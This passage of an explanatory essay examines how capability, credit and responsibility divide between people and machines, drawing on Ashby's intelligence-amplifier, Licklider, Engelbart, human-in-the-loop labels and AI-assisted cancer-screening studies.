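# Where intelligence resides in combined human–machine systems, from Ashby's intelligence amplifier to human-in-the-loop design

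## The question and the terms it needs

A person working with a machine can solve a problem better than the person could alone, which raises the questions of how intelligent the combination is and which part of it the intelligence belongs to. These questions go back at least to 1956, when W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), published a design for an "intelligence-amplifier". They now come up wherever people direct, check or approve the work of AI systems.

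In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025), 61 doctors from 17 countries looked for serious prostate cancer in MRI scans. Each doctor read 60 scans twice, at least four weeks apart. In one reading, the doctor had only the scan and the patient's details, while in the other an AI system also marked suspicious spots on the image and gave the patient a score from 1 to 10. Biopsies, surgery or years of follow-up showed that 122 of the 360 patients had the disease.

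The researchers scored the doctors and the AI by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen patient with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The doctors scored 0.882 alone and 0.916 with the AI. The AI alone scored 0.947.

So how intelligent is the doctor with the AI? The question runs together three others, and they can have different answers.

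### Location, credit and responsibility

Where the capability is located is a question about mechanism, namely which parts of the system produce a good verdict. The doctors gave each scan a standard risk category as well as the fine-grained suspicion score used to calculate the AUROC. In 2,465 of the 3,660 paired readings, the category was the same with and without the AI. In 608, it changed from negative to positive or the reverse, and only these changes could have affected how many cancers the doctors caught or how many patients without cancer they cleared. The AI did not cause all of these changes, since a doctor who rereads a scan a month later will sometimes disagree with the first reading.

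How to divide the credit is a separate question. One method is to measure each party's marginal contribution, which is how much the joint result changes when that party joins or leaves. Adding the AI to the doctors raised the AUROC by about 0.03, while adding the doctors to the AI lowered it by about the same amount. This method therefore gives the AI all the credit, but it leaves out the work of the engineers who built the AI and of the hospital staff who carried out the 10,207 earlier examinations used to build it.

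People don't assign credit by any such arithmetic, and the findings on how they do assign it are mixed. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), an essay on authorship, describes a "credit–blame asymmetry" in which people who use AI keep full responsibility for the result, while the public gives part of the praise to the system. Yet in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants who saw an AI assistant catch and correct a human adviser's errors did not trust the assistant correspondingly more. The findings may differ because praising a finished work is not the same as trusting an adviser.

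The question also bears on who answers for errors. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors. All of them read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan that an AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, and in the other the radiologist read it both before and after. Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of the duty of care in the first version, compared with 53% in the second. The AI's result and the radiologist's error were the same in both versions, which differed only in the extra reading before the flag appeared.

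Other facts can also change the verdict. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports earlier work by the same team, in which half the participants sided with the patient when both the doctor and the AI had missed the bleed. The share fell to a third when participants learned the AI's error rate. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) found that observers held the human member of a human–AI team more responsible for a joint failure than a member of a two-human team doing the same tasks. These are judgments about short written scenarios, and a real trial may go otherwise, but they establish that we cannot infer who will be held responsible solely from where the capability sits.

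### Coupling and loops

A *coupled system* is a person and a machine joined so that each affects what the other does next. *Feedback* joins them, which means that part of an output returns as an input and changes later outputs. The doctor and the AI in the prostate study were only half coupled, because the AI's marks influenced the doctor but nothing the doctor did altered the marks. A radiologist who outlined a doubtful region and had the software score it again would complete the feedback loop. The looser word "pair" covers both arrangements.

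Feedback does not need a person. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) surveys self-driving laboratories, where software runs a closed loop by using the results of one set of experiments to choose the next.

The usual labels for a person's place come from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) divided robotic weapons by whether they need a human command to attack, whether they attack under the eye of an operator who can override them, or whether they attack with no human involvement. The same scheme carries over to other work:

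- **Human in the loop:** a person must act or approve before the system's output takes effect. A radiologist who signs every report is in the loop.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Software that filed clear scans without waiting, under a supervisor who could pull any of them back, would be an example.
- **Human out of the loop:** the system acts and no person is in a position to intervene.

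These labels describe who has authority to stop what, but not how much the person contributes. Human Rights Watch itself counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because it judged the supervision too limited to matter. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, took a similar view of office decisions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It considers a decision in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, even when a person signs the decision.

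### Three baselines

To judge how well a human–machine pair does, its score has to be compared with those of the person alone and the machine alone. *Augmentation* means that the pair does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the pair does better than both the person alone and the machine alone. The prostate study found augmentation without synergy, since the pair scored 0.916, compared with 0.882 for the person alone and 0.947 for the machine alone.

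Augmentation isn't guaranteed either. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, a study of the same task, radiologists reached an AUROC of 0.86 alone and 0.87 with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The same machine can also produce different results with different partners. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) followed 24,543 women through South Korea's national screening programme. Breast specialists read each mammogram first without AI and then with it. General radiologists did the same in a separate simulation that did not affect the women's care.

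| Study and measure | Person alone | Machine alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twilt and colleagues, AUROC | 0.882 | 0.947 | 0.916 |
| Chang and colleagues, cancers found, specialists | 123 | 128 | 140 |
| Chang and colleagues, cancers found, general radiologists | 95 | 128 | 120 |

The specialists' row looks like synergy, but the general radiologists' row does not. The specialists' firmer advantage over the AI alone is in false alarms. With AI, they called back 4.53% of the women, while the AI alone would have called back 6.25%. They also found more cancers, 140 against the AI's 128, but that gap could easily be chance (p = 0.46). In addition, only the specialist's decision sent a woman for further tests, so a cancer that the AI alone had flagged could go unconfirmed. *The AI-STREAM Study*, a summary for a wider audience, concludes that the AI performed best as an assistant to specialists,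 which is too strong a claim for cancers found.

Synergy has a compact formal definition. Let L stand for the error that each party makes over a set of cases with known answers. Then the pair has synergy when

L(pair) < min{L(person), L(machine)}

and augmentation when L(pair) < L(person). Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, who use "complementarity" for synergy, point out how little the formula covers. It needs the true answers, so it can grade past cases but can't tell a doctor whether to trust the machine on this one. It is also purely relative. A person who is right 55% of the time and a machine that is right 56% of the time have synergy if together they reach 57%, while a pair at 94% lacks it if the machine alone reaches 95%. And it ignores both the size of the gain and what the gain cost in time and attention.

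Which baseline matters depends on the decision. A hospital that will keep its radiologists regardless and is deciding whether to buy the software needs to know about augmentation. A hospital deciding whether a radiologist should read every scan needs the machine-alone score, which researchers often leave out. The pooled experiments in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) show augmentation without synergy on average. They include 1,955 comparisons between human–machine pairs and people alone, but only 171 that allowed a test of synergy.

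### Bits, entropy, d-prime and Hedges' g

Ashby's working criterion of intelligence was *appropriate selection*, which means picking an acceptable answer from a set of possible ones. A *bit* is the amount of selection that halves the possibilities, so picking one of N equally likely items takes log₂ N bits. Suppose that exactly one of eight scans shows a cancer. Finding it takes three bits, because halving eight three times leaves one. If software correctly narrows the eight to two and a doctor picks the right one of those, the software has supplied two bits and the doctor one. The doctor's choice may still have been harder, because bits don't measure difficulty.

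*Entropy* extends the idea to possibilities that are not equally likely. It is the average number of bits of uncertainty about an outcome:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. In the prostate study 34% of patients had serious cancer, which gives 0.92 bits per patient, nearly a coin toss. In the Korean screening programme about 0.6% of women had a cancer that screening found, and the entropy is only 0.05 bits, since "no cancer" is almost always the right guess.

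*Conditional entropy* is the average uncertainty that remains about one thing after learning another. Working alone, the average doctor in the prostate study correctly called 94.3% of the cancers positive and 46.7% of the other patients negative. Hearing that doctor's verdict reduces uncertainty about whether a patient has cancer from 0.92 bits to about 0.78. With the AI, the two rates were 96.8% and 50.1%, and about 0.73 bits remain. The verdict thus removes roughly 0.15 bits unaided and 0.20 aided. These reductions are small because the doctors called about half of the other patients positive, so after a positive verdict the chance of cancer is still close to even.

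Those two rates have names. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that a reader catches, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people whom the reader correctly clears. A reader can always raise the first at the expense of the second by calling more scans suspicious, which takes no skill. *D-prime*, or detection sensitivity, separates skill from readiness to say yes:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

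Here the hit rate is the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity, and z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the reader cannot tell sick from healthy.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study, shows why this is useful. A Google system caught 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader caught 43.7%, but the system cleared slightly fewer healthy women, 94.3% against 95.2%. The system's d′ was about 1.68 and the reader's about 1.51, so the system was better at telling the two groups apart, not just more likely to flag cancer. For the prostate doctors, d′ rises from about 1.50 alone to 1.85 with AI. The formula assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width in sick and healthy patients. This is only roughly true, since a d′ of 1.50 would imply an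 AUROC of about 0.86 and the doctors actually scored 0.882.

Researchers can compare experiments that measured different things by using *Hedges' g*, a standardised effect size. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread within the groups, with a small correction because small samples exaggerate the result. Suppose 20 doctors working alone average 70 correct answers out of 100, 20 others with AI average 75, and the pooled standard deviation is 10. The uncorrected ratio is 0.5, and the correction reduces it to a g of 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, the average aided doctor does better than about 69% of the unaided ones. Because g has no units, researchers can pool a study of accuracy with a study of speed. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that gains in speed and accuracy with the same g need not be equally valuable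 to someone who has to choose between them.

### What different evidence can settle

No single kind of evidence answers all three questions. Conceptual argument can show that one way of drawing a system's boundary is coherent and another confused, but it can't measure how well any pair performs. Engineering doctrine records how designers meant to divide the work, and formal results prove what follows if their assumptions hold. Laboratory experiments can measure all three baselines, but under artificial conditions. Twilt and colleagues, for example, used old scans on an online workstation, and no patient's treatment depended on the results. Working systems have real stakes but seldom provide a machine-alone score, because few hospitals will run them without doctors to obtain one. Accident and court records show how institutions assigned blame, but only for failures serious enough that someone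 investigated or sued, and most malpractice cases settle out of court and leave no public record.

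## Ashby's argument that intelligence can be amplified

Ashby set out his case in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), published in *Automata Studies*, a collection edited by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. He wanted to show that people of ordinary ability could build a machine that solves problems beyond any human mind. He was thinking mainly of social and economic problems, and he thought it was no use waiting for a genius to solve them, since intelligence tests find few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He made a similar point about physical power, noting that the Romans could have bred stronger slaves without getting any closer to the steam engine.

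An engine lets a workman who can supply a tenth of a horsepower command a thousand. Ashby reckoned that an intelligence-amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier*, a notice of the paper, compared the device to the engine of a bulldozer. Ashby's underlying argument is more careful than the figure of a million, which is only rhetoric because an IQ score describes a person's standing in a population and no one's standing corresponds to a score that high.

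### Intelligence as selection

Ashby asked where the answers to people's problems can be found, rather than what intelligence really is, and replied that they are everywhere. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols. If each could have been any of 50, then 73 binary digits are enough to specify the whole equation. Molecules in the air turn left or right as they collide, and if we read those turns as binary digits, a cubic centimetre of air produces the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child might produce it too, but would just as readily write cos²x + sin²x = 2. With mathematical training, the child stops writing false equations and so becomes less productive and more selective.

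On this view, a genius deserves admiration for rejecting bad ideas rather than for having many, because ideas are easy to produce. Ashby found the same kind of selection in intelligence tests. A tester shows a child a toy car, a dog and a shoe, hides the dog under a cover, and asks what is there. The child passes by picking the right word from all the words they might have said.

Anyone can apply this working criterion to a person or a machine without looking inside. But the quantity of selection is a poor guide to intelligence. A chess player who picks one of 32 moves on each of 40 turns makes 200 bits of selection. A garden sieve that separates 1,000 lumps into stones and soil can make 1,000 bits, but nobody thinks the sieve is more intelligent. In his later paper *What is an Intelligent Machine?* (1961), Ashby argued that people and computers alike can select better than chance only by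 receiving and processing information. That suggests judging a selector by how much appropriate selection it achieves with the information it has, which the count of bits doesn't measure.

### The stoker, the sieve and the secretary

Before designing anything, Ashby answered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer can. He supposed that medieval engineers must have made the same objection about strength, saying that no machine worked by a man can give out more work than he puts in. Yet a stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running without breaking any law of physics.

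The stoker works in two stages. First he uses his own energy to lift coal into the furnace. Then the coal burns and raises steam, which drives the wheels. Energy is conserved in each stage, but the burning coal can release far more energy than the stoker used to lift it.

Ashby argued that selection can work in the same way. A gardener who chooses a sieve is selecting the tool that will pick the stones out of the soil. Company directors who appoint a personnel manager are likewise selecting the person who will select the staff.

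The stoker also shows that two ways of dividing credit can give different results. He supplies a tiny share of the energy, but his marginal contribution is the whole output, since the wheels stop without him. They would also stop without the coal, so its marginal contribution is just as large.

To illustrate how selection can be measured in bits, Ashby imagined telephoning for a plumber when he knew only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of about 15.6 bits. Ashby counted the increase from his 1 bit to her 15.6 bits as amplification.

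This is less impressive than it looks, because the two figures measure the same choice against different sets. Ashby himself noted that the degree of selection depends on what the selector starts from as well as on what gets selected. He illustrated this with a penny stamp in an exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the textbook he published in the same year. The stamp takes nearly 50,000 bits to specify as a pattern of 15,000 dots, each at one of 10 intensities, but only 1.6 bits as the design that the Queen picked from three submissions. Both figures measure an act of choosing, so neither is the amount of design "in" the stamp.

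If the secretary in the telephone example doesn't know that her employer was hesitating between two plumbers, his instruction has to single out one subscriber in 50,000, which takes 15.6 bits. She converts a name into a number, which is useful but adds nothing to the selection. If she does know about Brown and Green, one bit from him is enough, but the rest comes from her own knowledge and from a directory that other people compiled. Either way, most of the selection had been made before she opened the directory. The example shows that a small choice can set off a large one, but not that the intelligence resides wherever the larger number of bits is found.

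### A machine that rests only on an answer

The design joins two systems, X and S, so that each affects the other. X is the system with the problem, such as an economy, and S is the selector. The combination can come to rest only if both parts are at rest, so either part can keep the other moving, which Ashby called a power of veto.

The designer first names a condition that X should meet, which Ashby wrote as η (eta). He then builds S so that it can rest only when a signal from X shows that η holds. Until that happens, S keeps sending changes into X. The reasoning is short:

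whole system at rest ⇒ S at rest ⇒ η holds in X

The first arrow follows from what it means for a whole to be at rest, and the designer builds S to guarantee the second. He doesn't have to know which state of X will satisfy η. Like the gardener, he selects in two stages, because he chooses S and S then rejects the states of X that don't satisfy η.

A critic could reply that all the changes S tries must still come from the designer. Ashby answered this by connecting S to a source of random variation, such as a noisy vacuum tube, which S shuts off once η holds. Like the molecules in the air, the tube supplies possibilities that nobody had to think of.

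Ashby proved that if the system settles, it has settled on an answer, but his proof does not guarantee that it will settle. If no possible economy satisfied η, the machine would keep disturbing X forever.

Ashby had already built a small working example, the *homeostat*, which he finished in 1948 at Barnwood House Hospital. He made it from four Royal Air Force bomb-control units, wired so that each acted on the others. Each unit had a needle, and η was the condition that all four needles stay steady at the centre. A bystander could set the connections in any way. If the needles then wandered off, the selecting part changed the settings until they came back, working through about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The important point for Ashby was that he had not worked out beforehand which combinations would succeed.

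Any setting that steadied the homeostat's needles was good enough. If one in ten of its 300,000 settings did so, finding one was a selection of only 3.3 bits, compared with about 18 bits for picking one particular setting. The number of settings is therefore a poor measure of selection unless we also know how many of them would work.

Ashby built the homeostat before he developed his theory of amplification, and its first purpose was to show how a mechanical brain could adapt. The title of Peter Asaro's historical essay on Ashby's philosophy, *From Mechanisms of Adaptation to Intelligence Amplifiers* (2008), follows that order. Ezequiel Di Paolo (2006), lecturing on the same framework half a century later, called it thoroughly relevant but abstract, with many details left open. The statistician Cosma Shalizi admires Ashby, with reservations. In The Bactra Review's *The Self-Made Tapestry*,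 he describes Ashby's subject as essentially homeostasis and trial-and-error learning, which Ashby was trying to show are the same thing. He also calls Ashby's definition of adaptation "more than a little Pickwickian", meaning far from the word's ordinary sense. That criticism seems fair for the homeostat, which counts as adapted once its four needles stop moving. The homeostat does show that a machine can find a setting its maker didn't foresee, but it is very weak evidence that a machine could find a good economic policy.

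### How long the search takes

Ashby expected critics to object that a search through random possibilities would never finish, and he devoted about half the paper to this objection. The random motion of air molecules, read as a code, may spell out cos²x + sin²x = 1 a hundred thousand times a second, but a device that checked a million sequences a second would need roughly 300 million years, on average, to find it.

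Ashby's own first example, a chess problem, contains an error. He supposed that each side has ten men with six moves apiece, and asked how many possibilities a machine must examine to find White's best next two moves, allowing for Black's two. He calculated 6¹⁰ possibilities at each step and about 6⁴⁰ in all, which would take nearly a billion billion years to examine at a million a second. But a player moves only one man per turn, so each step offers about 60 moves. Four steps give 60⁴, or about 13 million, lines of play, which the same machine could examine in 13 seconds. If anything, the error supports his next point, that first estimates of search time are upper limits and can be far too high.

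He gave several reasons for this. A search can be run on a model instead of the real thing. The astronomers Leverrier and Adams found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, where sweeping the sky with a telescope might have taken a lifetime. Possibilities are also often linked, so fixing one thing fixes others. The four legs of a chair would have 24 ways to move if they were separate objects, but joined together they have 6. Many quantities change smoothly, so a designer can sample a few values and move towards the best. People also already know something about most problems. In one of Ashby's small examples, knowing roughly where the answers cluster cuts the average search from about 3.6 trials to 2.4.

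Finding the parts of an answer separately reduces the search the most. Suppose an answer has 1,000 components, each of which can take 100 values. Testing every combination would take 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, tests. A machine that tests a million combinations every microsecond would still need 10¹⁹⁸⁸ seconds. But if a tester can settle each component on its own, the search takes at most 100 tests per component, or 100,000 in all.

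The table adds two cases to Ashby's. In one, components interact in groups of ten, so the tester has to search each group as a whole. The other is the theoretical minimum of one test per bit of selection, which Ashby took from information theory.

| What each test can settle | Tests needed | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|
| Only a complete combination | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | more than 10¹⁹⁹² years |
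| A group of ten components | 10²² | about 300 trillion years |
| One component | 100,000 | a little over a day |
| Half of the remaining possibilities | 6,644 | under two hours |

The argument depends on which row a problem belongs in. Ashby thought there was reason to believe that social and economic systems often break up into nearly independent parts, at least for a time, but he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately. But in his own sample questions, he wanted the machine to find the best ratio of coal to oil production, the right yearly investment in heavy industry, and the right gap between skilled and unskilled wages, and changing any one of these would probably change the best values of the others.

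The faster search methods also need more detailed feedback than the basic design provides. S, as Ashby first described it, can only accept or reject a complete state of X. Searching by components requires a signal that, for example, component 17 is right while the other 999 are still wrong, and searching by halves requires one that shows which half holds the answer. The textbook gives the example of finding one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. It takes just over four minutes at one question a second, provided someone can answer the questions.

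Machines that play games need a similar kind of partial information. Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), observed that playing checkers by working through every reply to every reply is impossible. Game-playing machines worked more like expert but limited human players, who rely on strategic evaluations. Such an evaluation is an estimate, made before the game is over, of how good a position is, which lets a player discard most lines of play early. The programmer or learning process that supplies the evaluation has therefore supplied much of the selection.

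### Where the extra selection comes from

Ashby's textbook also contains a theorem that seems to forbid amplification outright. He called it the *law of requisite variety*. It concerns regulators, a regulator being anything that holds some quantity within limits in spite of disturbances. Suppose that a disturbance can take any of nine forms, that the regulator has three possible responses, and that no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. Then the regulator can reduce the outcomes to three at best. With variety V measured in bits, the law is

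V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

If a press photographer's twenty subjects all need different exposures or distances, the camera must have at least twenty settings for every picture to come out equally well. No invention can get round this, because the law of requisite variety follows from how the entries in a table can be arranged and does not depend on the properties of matter.

A regulator can therefore do no more than its capacity to receive and pass on information allows. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions whose manoeuvres amount to 10 million bits a day. His signallers can bring him about a seventeenth of that, and he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a 12-hour day. Unless the enemy's movements follow a pattern, he can't counter them all by personal command, however clever he is. The same limit applies to anyone who must personally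 correct everything a fast machine does. Later researchers used the same entropy measures to estimate an operator's share of responsibility.

Ashby argued that a person with limited capacity can build a regulator with greater capacity because amplification is really *supplementation*, in which the extra selection comes from another source. His example was a water bath that needs its temperature corrected 100 times a day. Each correction, up or down, takes one bit of selection, so a year's corrections take 36,500 bits. The thermostat gets those bits from the bath, whose temperature determines the direction of each correction. If building the thermostat takes 1,000 bits, the builder supplies only those 1,000, although he seems to have multiplied his effort about 36 times.

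In another of Ashby's examples, a man whose mains voltage fluctuates hundreds of times a second picks a stabiliser from a catalogue of three devices. His choice supplies 1.6 bits of selection, and the stabiliser then corrects more fluctuations than he could have corrected himself. Ashby conceded that the man blatantly depends on the manufacturer, but added that a crane driver depends no less blatantly on a power supply.

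Ashby thought that there were two correct ways to describe such cases. The engineer who designs a crane must know that it amplifies nothing, because all the power it gives out comes from somewhere. The man on the quay can forget this, because the crane lets him lift a locomotive that he otherwise couldn't. This distinction is the most useful part of Ashby's account for working out where intelligence resides. "Amplified" describes what the user can now get done, not where the selection came from. The sources of that selection include the manufacturer, the directory's compilers and the water bath.

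Ashby had begun this argument four years earlier in "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?", published in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1952. Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) also lists a talk on a mechanical chess player in the proceedings of that year's Macy Foundation conference on cybernetics. Roger Conant, who wrote papers with Ashby, summarizes the argument in his introduction to the reprint in *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (1981). The argument from design for the existence of God rests on the premise that no machine can show more design than its maker put into it. Ashby replied that it can, provided the maker lets it use information from its own experience. Its true designer is then both the person who built it and the environment that kept sending it information.

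Events supported the first half of this. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to play far better than Samuel did, and Conant noted that a computer had beaten the world backgammon champion while he was editing the book. The second half is a claim about credit. By that reasoning, the earlier examinations that went into the prostate study's AI would count as part of the AI's designer. Ashby thought that animals had found the method long ago. Genes build a brain that learns, and the surroundings supply much of the adult brain's detail that genes don't specify.

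This is a persuasive account of where the selection came from, but calling the environment a designer stretches the word. A chessboard doesn't choose what the machine learns, so somebody has to decide which games it plays and what counts as winning. Those decisions determine what the environment's information will be used for.

### A designer who sets the goal and leaves

The person in Ashby's scheme only states the condition η and builds a selector that enforces it. After that, he wrote, the process runs automatically as far as the designer is concerned. X and S affect each other, and neither is a person. In today's terms, the human is out of the loop once the machine starts, so the amplifier is closer to an autonomous problem-solver than to a partner. The American engineer Douglas Engelbart took up the phrase "intelligence amplification" in the 1960s, but he meant a person who goes on thinking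 with the help of tools.

The division works well for a thermostat because the owner can say exactly what he wants. The goal in Ashby's main example was harder to specify. He proposed asking the machine for a form of social organisation that would be stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week, and no family living on less than £500 a year. A country that consisted of one rich family would meet all three conditions, and a police state might too.

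The designer could add conditions until the bad answers are gone. But each added condition is a further selection by the designer, and Ashby said that the degree of that selection depends on which other conditions the designer might have named. His argument works only if the first stage is small and the second is large. If it takes a long and careful specification to rule out every society that people would hate, the first stage may not be small, and much of the intelligence will have gone into deciding what to ask for. The designer also couldn't correct an omission along the way, because the scheme has no channel for S to consult him before it settles. Ashby didn't discuss who would be responsible for the result.

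Ashby saw that the machine should search in a model where possible, which would at least spare the real economy from random experiments. Hajo Greif, in *The Action of the Brain*, contrasts Ashby's commitment to material, analogue modelling with Alan Turing's formal and computational methods, but the 1956 paper counts the digital computer as a kind of model too. Someone still has to build the model and decide what it may leave out. If it omits something that matters, the machine can settle on an answer that satisfies η in the model but doesn't work in the real economy.

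Nobody built the economic machine, and cybernetics collapsed as a movement. Alcibiades Malapi-Nelson (2015) writes that people usually blame outside causes such as lack of funding, but he looks for the reasons in cybernetics' theory of machines. The basic procedure outlasted the movement. In 1981 Conant wrote that artificial intelligence used it very commonly. He explained that a program generates possibilities easily and the hard part is selecting among them. In his view, anyone who writes a program to do the selecting has already amplified selection in Ashby's sense.

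## Arguments that the whole system does the thinking

Ashby's designer sets a goal, builds a selector and leaves, but the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted the person to keep working with the machine. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960; reprinted in Digital Equipment Corporation's *In Memoriam*, 1990), he hoped that people and computers would soon work so closely that the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought". That phrase attributes the thinking to the partnership rather than to the person. Other writers have since given reasons for describing it this way, and their critics reply that a person with a good tool is still the only one thinking.

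### A partnership of unlike members

In biology, symbiosis is a close union of two different organisms. Licklider's example was a fig tree that only one species of insect can pollinate. The insect's larva lives and feeds inside the tree's ovary, so each species depends on the other.

Licklider contrasted this with two existing kinds of system. In older machinery, the operator supplied all the direction and the machine merely extended an arm or an eye. In some newer automated systems, engineers had tried to replace people altogether, and the people who remained mainly did the jobs that had proved infeasible to automate. They were there "more to help than to be helped", and he suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines".

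Computers in 1960 could work only on problems that someone had fully formulated beforehand. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander formulates his problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and gets his answer next week, when the computer calculates for 47 seconds and prints 20 feet of numbers. By then the battle is long over. Licklider wanted a computer that could help while a person was still working out what to ask.

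His evidence that this would help was a study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record how "one moderately technical person" spent his working hours, and soon found that he was mostly keeping records. Even so, he estimated that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours on calculations to make them comparable, then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He also admitted that he chose problems largely by how much clerical work they would take.

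A study whose only subject was also the observer can't show how other scientists worked. If his estimate was right, a machine that did the preparatory work instantly would have made him nearly seven times as fast. But hours are a poor measure of who did the thinking, because the insight took seconds and depended on hours of calculation.

In Licklider's division of work, people would set goals, form hypotheses, choose criteria, judge results and handle rare emergencies. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and plot graphs. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but with "a clearly secondary status". That secondary role is now outdated, as shown by the prostate study, in which the AI outperformed the doctors.

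He also expected that the two contributions would sometimes blend too completely to separate. Suppose the person and the computer each recall relevant precedents, and the computer then suggests what the person was already inclined to do. If each would have reached the same decision alone, removing one changes nothing, so each has a marginal contribution of zero. The stoker and his coal pose the opposite problem, because removing either stops the whole factory.

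Licklider thought the partnership might be only temporary. To avoid arguing with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, he conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. Where capability lies could therefore change as machines improve, even if the person keeps the same job.

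### Intelligence as organization

Licklider assumed that partnerships can think, and Engelbart argued for it in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He pointed out that educated people are already heavily augmented. Someone with the same brain who grew up without cars or libraries could not drive through traffic or request a book. Engelbart attributed the difference to artifacts, language, methodology (the procedures people use to organize their work) and training. He called the combination the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained, and he held that the capability belongs to this system.

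The system works through a hierarchy of processes. Writing a memo involves planning it, developing the content, composing the text, producing a copy and distributing it. Each of these consists of smaller processes, down to pencil strokes and the muscle movements that make them. Some processes happen entirely in the person, some entirely in an artifact, and many combine the two. An executive process calls on the others in a suitable order.

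A small improvement low in the hierarchy can change everything above it. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a stylus that copies any line the writer sweeps it across. Writers could put down ideas in any order and rearrange them later, and they might then start keeping files that had been too much trouble to use. If so, what a tool adds on the first day may be very different from what it adds after people have reorganized their work around it. An experiment that gives people an unfamiliar tool for an afternoon measures only what it adds at first.

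Engelbart then looked for the "source of intelligence" in a computer that does something sophisticated. A programmer can break the job down into statements in a programming language, the smaller functions behind those statements, and basic machine commands. A machine designer can trace the commands to storage and arithmetic units, a logic designer can trace those units to gates, and a circuit engineer can trace the gates to transistors and resistors. Physicists can continue until they can explain no further. Each level consists of simpler processes, cleverly organized, and no single component contains the intelligence. Engelbart concluded that intelligence is "elusively distributed" through the hierarchy and depends on organization. He thought human intelligence arises from nerve cells in the same way.

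He called this effect *synergism*, meaning that things acting together achieve more than the sum of what they achieve separately. A person and a pencil show synergism because neither can write a memo alone. But organizing parts into a whole doesn't guarantee synergy. The whole can do worse than one of its parts, as the prostate doctors with AI did.

During Engelbart's study, people joked that he was looking for Ashby's intelligence-amplifier. He first rejected the term because he wasn't trying to increase anyone's native intelligence. He later accepted it, reasoning that the whole system shows more intelligence than an unaided person. The person remains part of the system whose intelligence grows, unlike the designer in Ashby's two-stage selection.

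This is a good argument against looking for one intelligent component, but it doesn't show that a person plus a machine is the right whole to call intelligent. The same descent through layers would work for the computer alone, the brain alone or an entire company. Engelbart also gave the person a special role. He wrote that the decision that solves a problem stems from the state of the person's "mental structure", and that the purpose of the system's earlier activity was to bring the structure to that state. His account therefore places the understanding in the person's head, even though many parts share the work.

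Licklider and Engelbart are therefore hard to sort into opposing camps. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of human–AI collaboration, presents Licklider's computer as an equal teammate and Engelbart's as a tool under human control. Licklider did compare working with a computer to thinking with a colleague, but he reserved goals and evaluation for people, at least in the early years. Engelbart, whom Tong associates with tools, said that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system.

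Engelbart also suspected that the physical tools people use to write and rearrange symbols affect their language and their ability to think. He could not easily test this by improving the tools, so he made one worse by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower and less precise, the letters had to be larger when the writer hurried, and copying a passage twice tired an untrained hand. He argued that if this had been the best pencil available, people would have kept different records, developed different forms of commerce and government, and written out fewer long arguments. The demonstration supports only the claim about handwriting, and the rest is plausible speculation. It does show how much of an apparently mental skill can depend on a light pencil. But depending on a tool does not by itself make the tool part of the system that thinks, since a writer also depends on a desk.

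### Where to draw the boundary

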